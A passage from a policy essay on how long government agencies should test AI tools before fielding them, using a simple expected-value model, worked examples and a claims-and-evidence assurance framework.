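The case for caution is strongest where nobody would notice a fault in use. Analysts may never find out that their triage tool is discarding the wrong messages, whereas commanders who find a planning tool useless will complain within a week. An office that checks ten outputs a week would check about 43 in 30 days, and even if all of them were right, the error rate could be nearly 7 per cent.

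A calculation shows how long a test is worth waiting for. Suppose a tool will be in service for *T* weeks. With probability *q* it is good and brings a benefit *b* each week. Otherwise it is bad and does harm *h* each week, which nobody notices. Fielding the tool at once is worth *qbT* − (1 − *q*)*hT* on average. If a test takes *t* weeks and always detects a bad tool, testing first is worth *qb*(*T* − *t*) on average. Testing first is therefore better when *t* is less than (1 − *q*)*hT*/(*qb*).

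If a tool has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and a bad one does twice as much harm each week as a good one does good, the limit on testing is half the tool's life. An image classifier that will be used for two years justifies up to a year of tests, and a language model that the supplier will replace in four months justifies up to two months. A six-month approval process would be reasonable for the classifier but useless for the language model, so it is fair to object to applying one timetable to both. If a bad tool does only a quarter as much harm as a good one does good, as might be the case when it drafts routine emails, the limit for the language model falls to about a week.

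Real tests miss some faults, so they justify a shorter delay than perfect tests would. Agencies can also release a tool for low-stakes work while they continue testing it for riskier uses, provided that in practice analysts use it only for the low-stakes work.

Some researchers argue that good assurance speeds up adoption. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, write that effective processes let organisations adopt AI quickly, but that both supply of and demand for assurance services remain limited. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the Pentagon, starts from the need to field AI faster. Under this framework, a team writes explicit claims about a system, attaches evidence for each, and keeps both up to date while the system is in use. For example, a team might claim that a summariser leaves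 out no more than 2 per cent of important facts, and attach the test results and the origin of the test documents. When the supplier changes the model, the team can see which claims need fresh evidence and repeat only those tests.

That saves time only if the team already has the test material. An office that has kept past questions with confirmed answers could test a new model on 300 of them in a week or two, well within Hegseth's 30-day deadline. An office that starts collecting questions when the model arrives will either miss the deadline or field the model without the evidence.
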